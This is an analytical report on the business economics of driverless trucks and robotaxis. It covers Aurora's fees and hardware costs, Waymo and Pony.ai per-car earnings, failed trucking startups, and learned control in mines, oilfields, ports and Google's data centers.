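Aurora expects its second-generation hardware to cost less than half as much as the first, but it hasn't published a price for the kit. It designed the hardware to last 1 million miles, so a $100,000 kit would cost 10 cents a mile, or about 12 percent of an 85-cent fee. A $200,000 kit would cost 20 cents a mile, or nearly a quarter of the fee.

Maday told analysts that small increases in component prices would hardly affect the margin per mile. That holds if the kit lasts 1 million miles, since an extra $5,000 would then add half a cent a mile. A truck driving 225,000 miles a year would take nearly four and a half years to reach 1 million, and a truck with average mileage would take more than eleven.

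Aurora may replace the hardware long before it wears out. The company is already starting to phase out the Peterbilt trucks with which it launched its driverless service, and its third generation of hardware is due less than 18 months after the second. If better hardware made a $100,000 kit obsolete after 500,000 miles, the kit's cost per mile would double to 20 cents.

From 2027, the supplier AUMOVIO will provide the hardware as a service. Aurora will presumably pay for it over time instead of buying each kit upfront, so it should need less cash to expand. The arrangement may raise the total cost, because AUMOVIO will want a return on the money it puts in.

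### Hirschbach's 500 trucks

Hirschbach's plan is the first large test of whether a carrier will buy on these terms. Deliveries are planned for 2027 and 2028. At 225,000 miles per truck, Hirschbach would pay Aurora about $96 million a year in fees and save about $20 million on drivers before any extra costs. Aurora says the deal could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, which is consistent with the estimated annual fees.

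The April memorandum doesn't firmly commit Hirschbach to buying the trucks. In July, Urmson said that the two companies were still working on the contract and that it would set the framework for other customers. How good the deal is for Hirschbach depends largely on the extra price of the trucks and who pays when a truck can't run. Even if Hirschbach owes Aurora nothing while a truck waits for a repair, it still has to make payments on the truck.

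Hirschbach's chief executive, Richard Stocking, says the system will take the "lengthier, less desirable routes" and leave human drivers more flexible. The savings are also largest on those routes, because an extra hour of handling matters less on a long trip and the limits on driving hours matter more. Hirschbach hauls refrigerated freight, and faster delivery of that freight can be worth paying for.

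### How much freight fits

In *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States* (2022), Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav estimated how much long-haul driving hub-to-hub automation could replace. They used a 2017 federal survey of shipments to estimate the driving hours the freight required, then separated highway driving from the local driving at each end. A system that could drive anywhere in the country and in any weather could take over up to 94 percent of long-haul drivers' hours. The share fell to 10 percent if the system could drive only in the southern states where most developers were testing, and was more than half if it could drive nationwide but only from April to September.

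A driverless system that could handle northern winters would therefore open far more freight than one that covered every highway in the Sun Belt.

The 94 percent is a share of long-haul hours, and much of that driving might not be worth automating. On a 200-mile trip, the saving of 17.8 cents per mile comes to about $36, so an extra hour of handling would cost more than the carrier saved. After interviewing drivers and others in the industry, Mohan and Vaishnav concluded that additional local driving was unlikely to make up for the lost long-haul hours, although developers had said it would.

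Aurora estimates that its system could serve 60 billion truck miles a year by 2028, including California, enough for about 267,000 trucks driving 225,000 miles each. The 12,248 trucks that analysts expect in 2030 would drive less than 5 percent of those miles. A lack of suitable freight therefore shouldn't limit Aurora for years, although the best routes will fill up first, and later customers may have shorter trips and fewer return loads.

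### The dispute over a driver shortage

Developers often say they are filling jobs carriers can't fill. In slides for the California Transportation Commission, Aurora (2026) said the industry will need 1.2 million more drivers over the next decade and that large fleets have driver turnover of more than 90 percent a year.

Neither number proves a driver shortage. The 1.2 million hires over ten years presumably include replacements for drivers who retire or leave, and an industry with an aging workforce needs many of those. High turnover can come from drivers moving between large carriers, which doesn't change the total number of drivers. Recruiting and training are still expensive for carriers, and a driving system would reduce those costs.

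In *Is the U.S. labor market for truck drivers broken?* (2019), an article in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' journal, the economists Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco found that the labor market for truck drivers worked about as well as those for other manual jobs. Drivers moved into and out of the occupation much as other workers did, and higher pay should attract more of them when they are scarce. They treated long-distance truckload carriers, where turnover is highest, as a special case.

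Recent wages don't suggest a general shortage either. ATRI reports that employment in long-distance trucking was below its 2024 level in the first half of 2026 and far below its pre-pandemic level. If carriers had badly needed drivers, they would probably have raised pay quickly, but wages rose 2.5 percent in 2025 while prices rose 2.7 percent. In March and April 2026, average weekly wages fell even as employment grew.

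Carriers can still struggle to staff particular routes, such as those that keep drivers away from home for days. The labor market may also be tightening, since executives at J.B. Hunt, Schneider and Werner have said they expect driver pay to rise. But ATRI expects pay to stay fairly stable because freight demand is weak.

The business case for a driverless truck doesn't require a driver shortage, but it depends on driver pay and benefits. If they rose by 5 percent, a truck that covers 225,000 miles a year would save about $11,600 more annually. If they fell by 17 percent, the saving at $0.85 would disappear. Large-scale automation could push pay down by leaving more drivers to compete for the remaining jobs. Each additional driverless truck would then be less profitable for the carrier unless Aurora lowered its price.

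## What a driverless taxi earns, and which business developers chose

A Waymo robotaxi takes in roughly $105,000 a year in fares, of which perhaps $34,000 is left after the direct costs of running the car. A driverless truck with enough freight could leave its developer almost three times as much. Waymo had both businesses and dropped trucks in 2023, while Aurora planned to enter both and put trucks first.

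### Fares and empty miles

Waymo doesn't publish its revenue, so estimates have to start from fares. om.co's *Is Waymo Worth $126 Billion?* (2026) put its average fare at about $18 in February 2026. The price-comparison company Obi found averages in San Francisco of $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). Waymo charges more than Uber and Lyft even though it has no driver to pay. Tesla charged only $8.17, but that fare is a poor guide to the cost of a driverless ride, because Tesla launched its Bay Area service with an employee at the wheel. Axios also thought Tesla was probably subsidizing the rides.

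*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes distance data from California's regulator for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the state, with an average of 4.25 miles between pick-up and drop-off. At $18 a ride, that is $4.24 per paid mile. But the cars drove 33.3 million miles in all, 47.9 percent of them without a rider. Each ride therefore took an average of 8.2 miles of driving, so at the same fare Waymo earned about $2.21 per mile driven.

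In the second quarter, with 41 percent of miles empty, the same fare would have produced about $2.68 per mile driven. Hubbard suggests that the share of empty miles may have risen because the fleet grew faster than demand, Waymo was moving cars into new territory, and the summer freeway pause left cars in the wrong places.

Waymo provides half a million rides a week. With the 4,488 cars in its November recalls, that is about 16 rides per car per day, down from 19 early in 2026, when it provided 400,000 rides a week with about 3,000 cars. Some of the newer cars are probably being tested or waiting for a city to open, but Waymo has to pay for them too. At 16 rides a day and $18 a ride, a car takes in about $105,000 a year. The $18 fare is probably close, since the research firm Sacra's estimate of Waymo's annualized revenue in February 2026, $355 million, implies about $17 a ride.

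### The cost of running the car

Estimates of what a Waymo costs to build vary widely. Sacra puts a fully equipped car at $80,000 or more. The website Live in the Future estimates $150,000 to $200,000 for the older Jaguars. Its depreciation figure implies about $100,000 for the newer Ojai, a van-like vehicle built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr.

The table uses the Ojai. Only the number of remote assistants and the miles per ride come from Waymo or its regulator. The other figures are outside estimates or illustrative assumptions.

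| Item | Basis | Dollars per car per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | 16 rides a day at $18 (estimate) | +105,100 |
| Car and sensors | $100,000 over four years (estimate) | −25,000 |
| Cleaning and depot | $40 a day (assumption) | −14,600 |
| Customer support, roadside help and card fees | $1.50 a ride (assumption) | −8,800 |
| Insurance | Live in the Future's estimate | −8,000 |
| Remote assistants | 70 on duty for 3,000 cars, at $30 an hour (wage assumed) | −6,100 |
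| Maintenance and tires | 10 cents a mile (assumption) | −4,800 |
| Charging | 8 cents a mile (assumption) | −3,800 |
| Left over | | +34,000 |

The costs are about $1.49 per mile driven, close to the $1.40 in Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*. Before depreciation, the car brings in $59,000 a year more than it costs to run, so it would pay back its $100,000 price in about 20 months. A $175,000 Jaguar would take three years to pay for itself.

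The result depends much more on how busy the car is than on how far it drives empty. An extra ride each day adds about $5,500 a year, while an empty mile costs about 18 cents in electricity, maintenance and tires. An empty mile in a driverless truck costs the carrier about $1.60. A taxi company can therefore tolerate far more empty driving than a trucking company can, provided the extra miles don't shorten the car's life much.

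Fares matter just as much. If competition pushed Waymo's average fare down to about $12, the company would have nothing left after costs, and at Tesla's price it would lose money on every car.

FutureSearch cites a rule of thumb that a $125,000 robotaxi pays for itself in a year if it makes 30 trips a day. The figures in the table give about 11 months. But Waymo's cars make roughly half that many trips a day. FutureSearch also calculates a payback of three or four months from the Ojai's base price of around $32,000, but that price excludes the sensors and computers the vehicle needs to drive itself.

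### Break-even in Guangzhou and Shenzhen

Pony.ai, the Chinese developer, says its newest robotaxis have covered their own costs in Guangzhou since November 2025 and in Shenzhen since February 2026. In Shenzhen, each car averaged 23 orders and 338 yuan (about $50) a day, or about $18,000 a year, a sixth of what a Waymo takes in. A car can break even on so little only if almost all its costs are low. Pony.ai cut the cost of the parts in its driving system by 70 percent from one generation to the next. Its insurance premium per car has fallen to about 40 percent of the premium for a taxi with a human driver, according to the company's third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

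Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) lists the costs Pony.ai includes when it calculates break-even: depreciation, charging, maintenance, remote assistance, insurance and ground staff. The calculation leaves out research at headquarters, the cost of starting up in a new city and expansion abroad. In the third quarter of 2026, the company made a gross profit of $7.9 million and had operating expenses of $76.6 million, so gross profit would have to grow almost tenfold to cover them. For 2025, Caixin Global (2026) reports robotaxi revenue of 116 million yuan and an adjusted net loss of 1.2 billion yuan.

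Pony.ai's chief technology officer, Lou Tiancheng, says 100 robotaxis need only three people for daily operation. Huxiu points out that the company hasn't fully explained whether this includes remote assistance or engineering support. At that ratio, the 2,768 cars Pony.ai had in September would need 83 people. The company employed 481 people in operations at the end of 2025, when the fleet was much smaller, although some of them presumably worked on trucks. Waymo has 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time, or 2.3 per 100 cars, but covering every hour of the week takes at least four times as many employees.

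Baidu's robotaxi service had reached 30 cities by October 2026. Its size alone doesn't reveal whether its cars cover their costs.

### A year of truck against a year of taxi

The next table compares the taxi with a truck whose carrier pays Aurora's planned fee of 85 cents a mile. It shows the truck at two mileages, the one Aurora reports for Werner's trucks and the national average.

| Per vehicle per year | Busy truck | Average truck | Robotaxi |
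|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 225,000 (reported) | 85,991 (survey) | 47,700 (estimate) |
| Driver cost removed | $231,000 (from survey) | $88,000 (from survey) | $64,000 (estimate) |
| Developer's revenue | $191,000 (planned price) | $73,000 (planned price) | $105,000 (estimate) |
| Developer's capital | $100,000 for the driving system (assumption) | $100,000 (assumption) | $100,000 for the whole car (estimate) |
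| Left after direct costs | $96,000 (assumes half the fee) | $37,000 (assumes half the fee) | $34,000 (estimate) |

The taxi's driver cost assumes that a person would complete two rides an hour and earn $22 an hour. A truck driver costs about $62 for each hour of driving at 60 mph, partly because the per-mile rate also has to cover unpaid waiting. A busy truck is also on the road for ten hours a day, so automating it saves more than three times as much in driver costs as automating a taxi.

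The taxi company makes up part of the difference by collecting the whole fare, including the share that Uber or Lyft would keep. Aurora collects only the fee for driving. Aurora forecasts that it would collect about $400,000 a year if it owned the truck, but it would also have to buy the tractor, for perhaps $180,000.

A driverless truck's financial advantage over a taxi depends almost entirely on how much the truck is used. At average mileage, a truck leaves its developer with about as much money as a taxi does. Forecasters who expected trucks to earn more were right if carriers could keep each truck working ten hours a day, but most trucks don't have that much work.

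Human drivers' pay can also change after robotaxis arrive. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports data from the company Gridwise showing that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo came to the city. The timing doesn't prove that Waymo caused the decline. If drivers accept lower pay to win back riders, Uber and Lyft can cut their fares, and Waymo would have to lower its fares too.

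Neither business comes close to covering its developer's overhead. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division also sells internet service. Half a million rides a week at $18 each would account for $117 million of the quarter's revenue, and Waymo's share of the loss is unknown.

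Waymo was aiming for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 (Yicai, *Waymo拟利用50亿美元融资将自动驾驶车队规模扩至原来5倍*, 2026) and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). If each of the 20,000 cars cleared $34,000 a year, they would bring in $680 million, about a twelfth of what Other Bets is losing at its current rate. Aurora would need 5,600 to 11,100 busy trucks to cover its entire loss. A truck developer therefore needs far fewer vehicles to break even, if it can get them on the road and keep them busy.

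### Why Waymo set trucks aside

Waymo put its first self-driving truck on the road in spring 2017, according to *Waymo Decouples from Autonomous Truck Market* (Park, 2023). In 2020 it formed a trucking unit, Waymo Via, and agreed with Daimler Truck to develop a tractor with duplicated controls. Waymo hauled trial loads for J.B. Hunt and UPS.

On July 26, 2023, Waymo's chief executives announced that they would put off commercial trucking and most technical development for it. They cited "tremendous momentum and substantial commercial opportunity" in ride-hailing. Waymo said it would keep working with Daimler on the tractor and that its progress on freeways would carry over to trucks. It ended the trials with J.B. Hunt and UPS and gave no date for returning to trucking.

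People wanted the rides. That May, Waymo had said it hoped for a tenfold increase, and 13 months after the announcement it was giving 100,000 paid rides a week. But the company was also under pressure to save money. Alphabet had laid off 12,000 people in January, and Waymo had cut 8 percent of its own staff by March, according to FreightWaves' *Waymo Via backs away from autonomous trucking*. TTNews' *Waymo Via to Focus on Ride-Hailing Over Autonomous Trucking* linked the decision to Alphabet's new financial discipline and noted that Waymo had made more progress earning money from taxis than from trucks.

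Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, the founder of Starsky Robotics, called the decision ridiculous given trucking's potential. He was not surprised, though, since "a research lab within a research lab is an obvious area to cut" when Google faced competition from OpenAI. Richard Bishop, a consultant on automated vehicles, told Park that slow federal rulemaking had probably influenced Waymo's board.

Cost-cutting explains why Waymo would give up one of its two businesses but not why it gave up trucks. Bishop's explanation is weaker, because federal rules had changed little by the time Aurora launched in 2025. Daimler's unfinished tractor may have mattered more. In 2023, Waymo already had driverless cars with backup brakes and steering carrying paying passengers. Its trucks still needed the Daimler tractor, and Daimler was aiming for 2027 to bring driverless trucks to market with Torc Robotics, the developer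 it controls. Waymo would have had to wait years for a return on trucks, however large.

### Why Aurora chose trucks

Aurora started with trucking instead. The comparison above supports its 2020 claim that trucking had the best unit economics, at least for busy trucks. Aurora's fixed routes also support its claim that freight customers are easier to serve.

Aurora also had no ride-hailing app with customers and no parent company that could buy thousands of cars, while Waymo had both. Under driver as a service, a carrier pays for the truck and finds the freight. This makes trucks more attractive to a company that has to raise its own money, though Aurora did not list it among its reasons.

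Taxis were still part of Aurora's plan. In December 2020, Aurora agreed to take over Uber's self-driving car unit, and Uber invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Less than a week before Waymo's announcement in 2023, Aurora raised $820 million, and FreightWaves reports that Uber bought the most new shares. So investors were still willing to finance driverless trucks that summer, at least when they thought the developer was ahead.

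### Five truck programs that ended

Uber, Starsky, Locomation, Embark and TuSimple all left American trucking between 2018 and 2023. They had different problems.

In July 2018, **Uber** closed the truck unit it had bought with Otto, saying it wanted its whole self-driving team to work on cars. It did not blame the trucks' driving or hardware. Four months earlier, one of its test cars had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had also just settled a lawsuit in which Waymo accused it of using trade secrets that Levandowski had taken from Google. Uber was losing money and had a ride-hailing business that robotaxis could help or destroy, so cars were the obvious program to keep.

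**Starsky** came closest to giving a technical explanation. In a farewell post in March 2020, Seltz-Axmacher wrote that machine learning had fallen short of its reputation and that each improvement cost much more than the last. He also blamed investors, who had not rewarded safety work they could not see and disliked the company's plan to run its own trucks. A funding round had collapsed in November 2019, five months after Starsky's run on Florida's Turnpike. In the same post, he called it an open secret that robotaxis had no business model. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public seven months after the post.

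Locomation, a Pittsburgh startup, avoided the hardest part of the problem by planning two-truck convoys in which one person drove the front truck while a second rested in the one behind, and then they swapped. One carrier, Wilson Logistics, agreed in 2020 to equip at least 1,120 trucks with its system. Locomation closed in early 2023, apparently because it couldn't raise more money. Its closure despite such a large agreement is a reason for caution about Hirschbach's memorandum for 500 trucks.

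**Embark** went public in late 2021 at a valuation of about $5 billion. In March 2023, it laid off most of its staff. Its chief executive, Alex Rodrigues, told employees that investors had turned away from companies without revenue just as truck manufacturers' schedules were slipping. Embark needed the manufacturers' trucks to sell its driving system at scale, and it could not afford to keep paying its engineers until the trucks were ready. The software company Applied Intuition bought Embark that year for about $71 million.

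**TuSimple** raised about a billion dollars when it went public in 2021 and still had hundreds of millions when it wound down its American business in late 2023. Its technical record was mixed. It completed a run with nobody aboard in December 2021, but the Tucson crash followed four months later. Its later troubles were mostly managerial. Federal agencies investigated its ties to a Chinese truck startup, the board dismissed Hou as chief executive in October 2022, and the truck manufacturer Navistar ended their joint development that December. TuSimple then lost its planned source of trucks with duplicated controls.

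Lack of money was the immediate cause of failure at Starsky, Locomation and Embark. Lack of a suitable truck contributed to the end of Embark and TuSimple, and was probably one reason Waymo left trucking. Only Starsky's founder named the technology as the main cause.

These causes overlap, though. A company whose system is ready sooner needs less money, and investors often leave because technical problems have delayed a launch. Founders and executives also look better to their next employer or investor if they blame the market, so the public record probably understates technical failure.

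### A rich parent or slower streets

One explanation for the taxis' lead is that Waymo's owner, Alphabet, can absorb billions of dollars in losses. In the third quarter of 2026, the loss at Other Bets, the Alphabet segment that includes Waymo, equaled about five days of Alphabet's operating income. No truck developer has had such support for so long, and Waymo needed it between 2020 and 2023, when its service grew slowly. An independent startup with the same cars and equally few riders might have closed, as Starsky did.

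But Alphabet could have paid for trucks just as easily. It funded both programs for six years and then kept only the taxi program, so its wealth can't explain why Waymo chose taxis over trucks.

Pony.ai also had both businesses, but without a wealthy parent company. In 2022, its trucks brought in $22.4 million and its robotaxis $9.0 million. In 2024, trucks brought in $40.4 million and robotaxis $7.3 million. Robotaxis nearly caught up only in the third quarter of 2026, with $17.8 million to the trucks' $18.0 million. Trucks were the better business for Pony.ai while they still had people in them. Much of the truck revenue came from hauling freight for one logistics company, Sinotrans, and Pony.ai earned it whether or not the trucks drove themselves. Yet Pony.ai removed the driver from its taxis first, and it now has thousands of robotaxis.

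Robotaxi developers with rich parent companies have also failed. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before it gave up. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. In trucking, Daimler has backed Torc since 2019, but Torc has yet to launch.

Waymo was already far ahead when it raised its largest sums, so they can't explain its lead. It had raised about $3.25 billion from investors when it opened its driverless service in October 2020, on top of what Alphabet had spent since 2009. The $16 billion round came in February 2026, followed in October by a $5 billion loan led by Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street. The loan was Waymo's first debt, and Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, gives the interest rate as 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. Even with Alphabet as its parent, Waymo pays that premium for risk, which alone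 costs $262 million a year, or $13,000 for each of the 20,000 cars it plans to have.

The other explanation is that slower streets let taxi developers launch earlier and learn faster. The best evidence comes from Waymo, which had the same parent company throughout but opened freeways to riders five years after city streets. Its repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes suggests that the delay was not only commercial.

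The part about learning has less support. In California, Waymo's collisions fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third. The third-quarter rate, 6.0 per million miles, was the lowest in seven quarters, but its cars stopped for remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters. A developer can also learn with a driver still in the vehicle, as Aurora did when it collected 5.3 million commercial miles, mostly with people at the wheel. An early launch gives a developer fares and gives investors a reason to stay. Waymo had both by 2020, while Aurora had to raise money for another four and a half years on the promise of a service.

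Slower streets and the lack of a suitable truck therefore explain the order better than Alphabet's money does. Money had more effect on which companies survived long enough to benefit.

A head start may explain part of the gap. Google began working on self-driving cars in 2009 and took 11 years to open a driverless service to the public. Aurora took only nine years from its founding to launch its trucks, but it could buy sensors that didn't exist in 2009 and hire people with experience in the field. Its chief executive, Urmson, had spent years leading Google's car project.

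## Learned control in mines, oilfields, factories and data centers

Driverless trucks began hauling ore in a Chilean mine in 2008, 17 years before Aurora's launch in Texas. They followed surveyed paths and hand-written rules, so they are better evidence for the value of removing a driver than for that of AI. Learned control came to closed sites later, first in data centers and then in oilfields and chemical plants.

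In learned control, a policy fitted to data or experience controls the machine. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 20°C follows a rule someone wrote. If a program instead sets the heating using a model fitted to months of temperature records, part of the control is learned. In most real systems, engineers write the goal and the limits, and a fitted model recognizes objects or predicts what each setting will do.

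### Haul trucks in mines

The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu put its first commercial fleet of driverless trucks to work in 2008 at Gabriela Mistral, a copper mine owned by Chile's state company Codelco. The mining company Rio Tinto began a trial of Komatsu's trucks at an iron ore mine in Western Australia at the end of that year. Caterpillar's driverless trucks followed around 2013 at Fortescue and BHP mines in the same region. The largest of these trucks carry about 300 tons.

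A mine can redesign its whole site around the trucks. Staff map the haul roads and mark where each truck should load and dump. A central computer assigns each truck a route and reserves the next stretch of road for it. The truck follows that route by satellite positioning while radar or laser sensors scan for obstacles, and it stops if it detects one or loses its radio link. People need permission to enter the trucks' operating zone on foot, and every other vehicle there has to carry a transmitter so the system can locate it without having to recognize it from camera images.

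None of this requires machine learning, because the mine has removed most situations in which a truck would have to predict what a person will do, though it can't remove them all. In 2014, at an intersection in BHP's Jimblebar mine, a manned water truck turned into the path of a driverless truck, which couldn't stop in time.

Rio Tinto reported in early 2018 that each of its driverless trucks had worked about 700 hours more than an ordinary one in the previous year, and that loading and hauling cost about 15 percent less. If an ordinary truck works around 6,000 hours a year, that is a gain of about 12 percent, mostly because driverless trucks don't stop for breaks and shift changes. Fortescue claimed a 30 percent gain in productivity. These are the companies' own comparisons, and a mine that introduces driverless trucks also tends to improve its roads and dispatching, which would help trucks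 with drivers too. Juliana Parreira's doctoral thesis, *An interactive simulation model to compare an autonomous haulage truck system with a manually-operated system* (2013), avoids that problem by simulating the same mine with each kind of truck. The driverless fleet also did better in the simulation, but that result depends on Parreira's assumptions about human drivers.

Driverless trucks save more on labor in a mine than on a highway. A haul truck that runs day and night needs four or five drivers. If each driver costs a remote mine $150,000 a year (an assumed figure), removing them saves $600,000 to $750,000 per truck each year, about three times the driver cost of the busiest highway truck.

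Even so, Rio Tinto had converted only about 80 of its roughly 400 trucks in the region by the end of 2017, nine years after its first trial. The research firm GlobalData counted about 2,080 driverless haul trucks worldwide in mid-2024, while mines use tens of thousands of large trucks. One obstacle is that much of the cost doesn't depend on the number of trucks. If the radio network, control room and training cost $20 million, that is under $300,000 per truck for a fleet of 70 but $2.9 million for a fleet of seven. A mine with only a few years of ore left may also never recover the money.

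Newer mine trucks use more learned control. In May 2025, the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia introduced 100 driverless electric trucks at once. Chinese systems from this generation usually use neural networks to identify vehicles, people and rocks, but a central dispatcher still assigns the routes.

### Kodiak's sand trucks in the Permian Basin

Kodiak's oilfield trucks are the closest link between mine automation and highway trucking. Kodiak AI says it uses "a single AI architecture across use cases", so much of the software that drives its sand-hauling trucks is also meant to drive freight trucks between cities.

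The customer is Atlas Energy Solutions, which sells the sand that oil companies pump into wells to hold open cracks in the rock. Atlas moves sand on a 42-mile conveyor from Kermit, Texas, into New Mexico, and trucks carry it from loading points on the conveyor to the wells. Kodiak made its first driverless delivery there in May 2024, and its own trucks then ran on a 21-mile off-road route. Atlas took over two trucks that December and began driverless service on the 18th, according to Kodiak Robotics' *Kodiak Delivers First Customer-Owned Autonomous RoboTrucks to Atlas* (2025). The two trucks had delivered 100 loads by late January.

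These trucks run with nobody in the cab, which Aurora's highway trucks didn't do in their first year. A lot of the difference comes from the roads, which are private and have traffic averaging under 20 mph, Atlas said in JPT's *Robo Trucks Ready To Begin Sand Hauling in the Permian Basin*. With half a second of delay and gentle braking, a truck stops in about 18 meters at 20 mph, compared with 155 meters at 65 mph. If a fault occurs at the lower speed, the truck can usually stop where it is, so it doesn't need a shoulder to pull onto.

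The site is less orderly than a mine. The trucks share some roads with ordinary traffic, as a photograph in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Atlas Expands Kodiak Driverless Truck Fleet in Permian Basin* (2026) shows, and they must cope with heat and dust storms. Private roads also allow heavier loads. In 2026, Kodiak and Atlas began running one truck with three trailers, at a combined weight of more than 135 tons. This combination weighs over three times as much as a fully loaded highway truck, but at 20 mph it has about a third of the kinetic energy of the highway truck at 65 mph.

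Kodiak's trucks navigate with cameras, radar and lidar, and the company told investors that the system has "20-plus learned AI pathways" and doesn't rely on highly detailed maps, according to MarketBeat's *Kodiak AI CEO*. People still set the system's limits, and the contract lets Atlas run the trucks only within an approved operating domain that specifies routes, weather, speed limits and radio coverage. Kodiak also had to complete a safety case for the oilfield before removing the driver, and it needs a separate one for highways.

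| Date | Driverless trucks | Total paid driverless hours |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2026 | 28 | about 23,400 |
| End of June 2026 | 35 | 40,000 |
| End of September 2026 | 37 | about 58,000 |

The June figures and the growth since March come from Kodiak AI's *Form 8-K* (2026). The September hours come from CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). A press release from Atlas Energy Solutions (2026) gives more than 23,500 hours for the first quarter, but the figure is almost exactly Kodiak's running total since 2024, so it is probably a mistake.

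The fleet may well drive more driverless miles than Aurora's. If the trucks averaged 10 mph, including stops, their 18,000 hours in the third quarter would come to 180,000 miles. At its pace in the first half of the year, Aurora would drive 117,000 miles in a quarter.

But each truck worked only about five and a half paid hours a day, while developers advertise round-the-clock running. Kodiak delivered more than 300,000 tons in the second quarter, or about 50 loads a day at Atlas's earlier average of 64 tons per load. On its best day, July 20, the fleet delivered 176 loads. The trucks can evidently do much more than they usually do, so they may be waiting for wells that need sand, or for loading and repairs. Atlas delivered 6 million tons to wells in the second quarter (Atlas Energy Solutions, 2026), so driverless trucks carried roughly 5 percent of the total.

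### What Atlas pays

Kodiak charges its customers a license fee per mile or per vehicle, as Kodiak explained in June 2025. Its contract with an Atlas subsidiary, Kodiak Robotics' *Master Services Agreement* (2024), uses a fee for each truck, starting when Atlas accepts the truck. The public copy hides the prices but shows how the two companies divide the costs:

- Atlas buys the truck and pays separately for the backup steering and brakes.
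- Kodiak keeps ownership of its sensors and computers, and removes them when the license ends.
- Kodiak pays for any safety drivers it needs, and pays Atlas a penalty for each day that it finishes fitting a truck late.
- If Kodiak's technology keeps trucks out of service too much, or its staff respond too slowly, Atlas gets a credit on its next bill.

The credit covers a risk that Hirschbach and Aurora were still negotiating in July 2026, although the contract caps the credit at a share of the month's fees. Atlas had to buy its first trucks only after Kodiak met agreed milestones. After Kodiak met them, Atlas committed in April 2025 to 100 trucks, a firmer promise than Hirschbach's memorandum.

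The fee can't be much above $280,000 a year per truck. Kodiak's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3 million, including $0.5 million of one-time defense work (Wallace 2026, *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). Dividing the other $2.5 million by an average of 36 trucks gives $69,000 per truck for the quarter, or about $280,000 a year, and some of that money came from freight hauled with a safety driver. Kodiak's target for the end of 2027 is 200 trucks earning more than $50 million a year, or about $250,000 each.

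Kodiak is still losing money, with an operating loss of $43.7 million in the second quarter. Running trucks and hauling freight cost it $10.6 million that quarter, three times its revenue. It ended September with $114 million and expected to use $42 million to $44 million in the next three months. At that rate, unless it raises more, it would run out of money around the middle of 2027, when it is due to deliver Atlas's hundredth truck.

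Atlas hasn't published a cost per ton for trucks with and without drivers, so its return is unknown. Its decision to expand from two trucks to 37 suggests that it is satisfied with the return or expects to be once the fleet is larger. Atlas plans to send the trucks onto public roads by early 2027, where they could reach more wells but would face more traffic. So far the oilfield service has grown mainly within one customer, though Kodiak is starting a pilot with West Fraser, a Canadian wood products company.

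### Port trucks in China

Ports removed drivers before mines did. In 1993, a container terminal in Rotterdam began using driverless carriers guided by transponders buried in the pavement. Large Chinese terminals at Qingdao and Shanghai opened in 2017 with similar carriers that followed magnetic markers. These vehicles follow fixed rules on ground that people don't enter.

Chinese developers then built trucks that used satellite positioning, cameras and lidar instead of buried markers, so an existing port could be automated without digging up its pavement. In October 2021, the port of Tianjin opened a terminal with 76 of these trucks. They use learned perception to recognize containers, cranes and other vehicles, while a central system sends each truck to its next crane. The port reported that the terminal needed 60 percent fewer workers than a conventional one, used 17 percent less energy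 per container and cost 30 percent less to build than other automated terminals. Those figures cover automated cranes as well as trucks, so the return on the trucks alone is unclear.

McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* (2018) found that operating costs at automated ports fell by 15 to 35 percent, but productivity also fell, by 7 to 15 percent, when people in the industry had expected it to rise. A crane sits idle if the vehicle beneath it is late, and a rule-based system can handle a damaged container or a mislabeled load badly. Many of those ports predate learned perception. It may help with such exceptions, but there is little independent evidence that it does.

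Self-driving trucks at Chinese ports have also been slow to expand beyond them. Trials across the 32-kilometer Donghai Bridge, which links Shanghai's Yangshan port to the mainland, began in 2019 with people aboard.

### Cooling Google's data centers

Google had a learned system controlling the cooling of its data centers by 2018. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to remove. The equipment interacts in complicated ways. Running the towers harder, for example, can reduce the chillers' work, but how much depends on the weather and the computing load.

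In 2014, Google engineer Jim Gao trained a neural network on two years of sensor records to predict a data center's power usage effectiveness, which is its total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. In 2016, Google DeepMind used similar networks to recommend settings to the staff. In tests at a working data center, cooling used up to 40 percent less electricity with the recommendations turned on than with them off.

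The saving is a much smaller share of the total electricity bill. DeepMind said the 40 percent cut in cooling energy equaled a 15 percent cut in overhead. At Google's average PUE of about 1.12, that lowers overhead from 12 percent of the computers' electricity to 10.2 percent, which saves only 1.6 percent of the data center's electricity. But Google used about 10 terawatt-hours in 2018, and saving 1.6 percent of that would be worth nearly $10 million a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, using software Google had already paid to develop.

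The 2018 version controlled the equipment directly. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how each possible set of actions would affect energy use and temperatures, and chose the set that would use the least energy while staying within the safety limits. It discarded actions whose effects it couldn't predict confidently. The data center's own control system then checked the instructions again. Operators could take over at any time, and the ordinary rules resumed automatically if the learned system failed. People set the goal and the limits, and the system learned to predict what each action would do.

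Savings started at about 12 percent and rose to about 30 percent over nine months as the system collected more data. Google measured them against the cooling system's past performance, which is a weaker test than switching the controller on and off because weather and workloads change.

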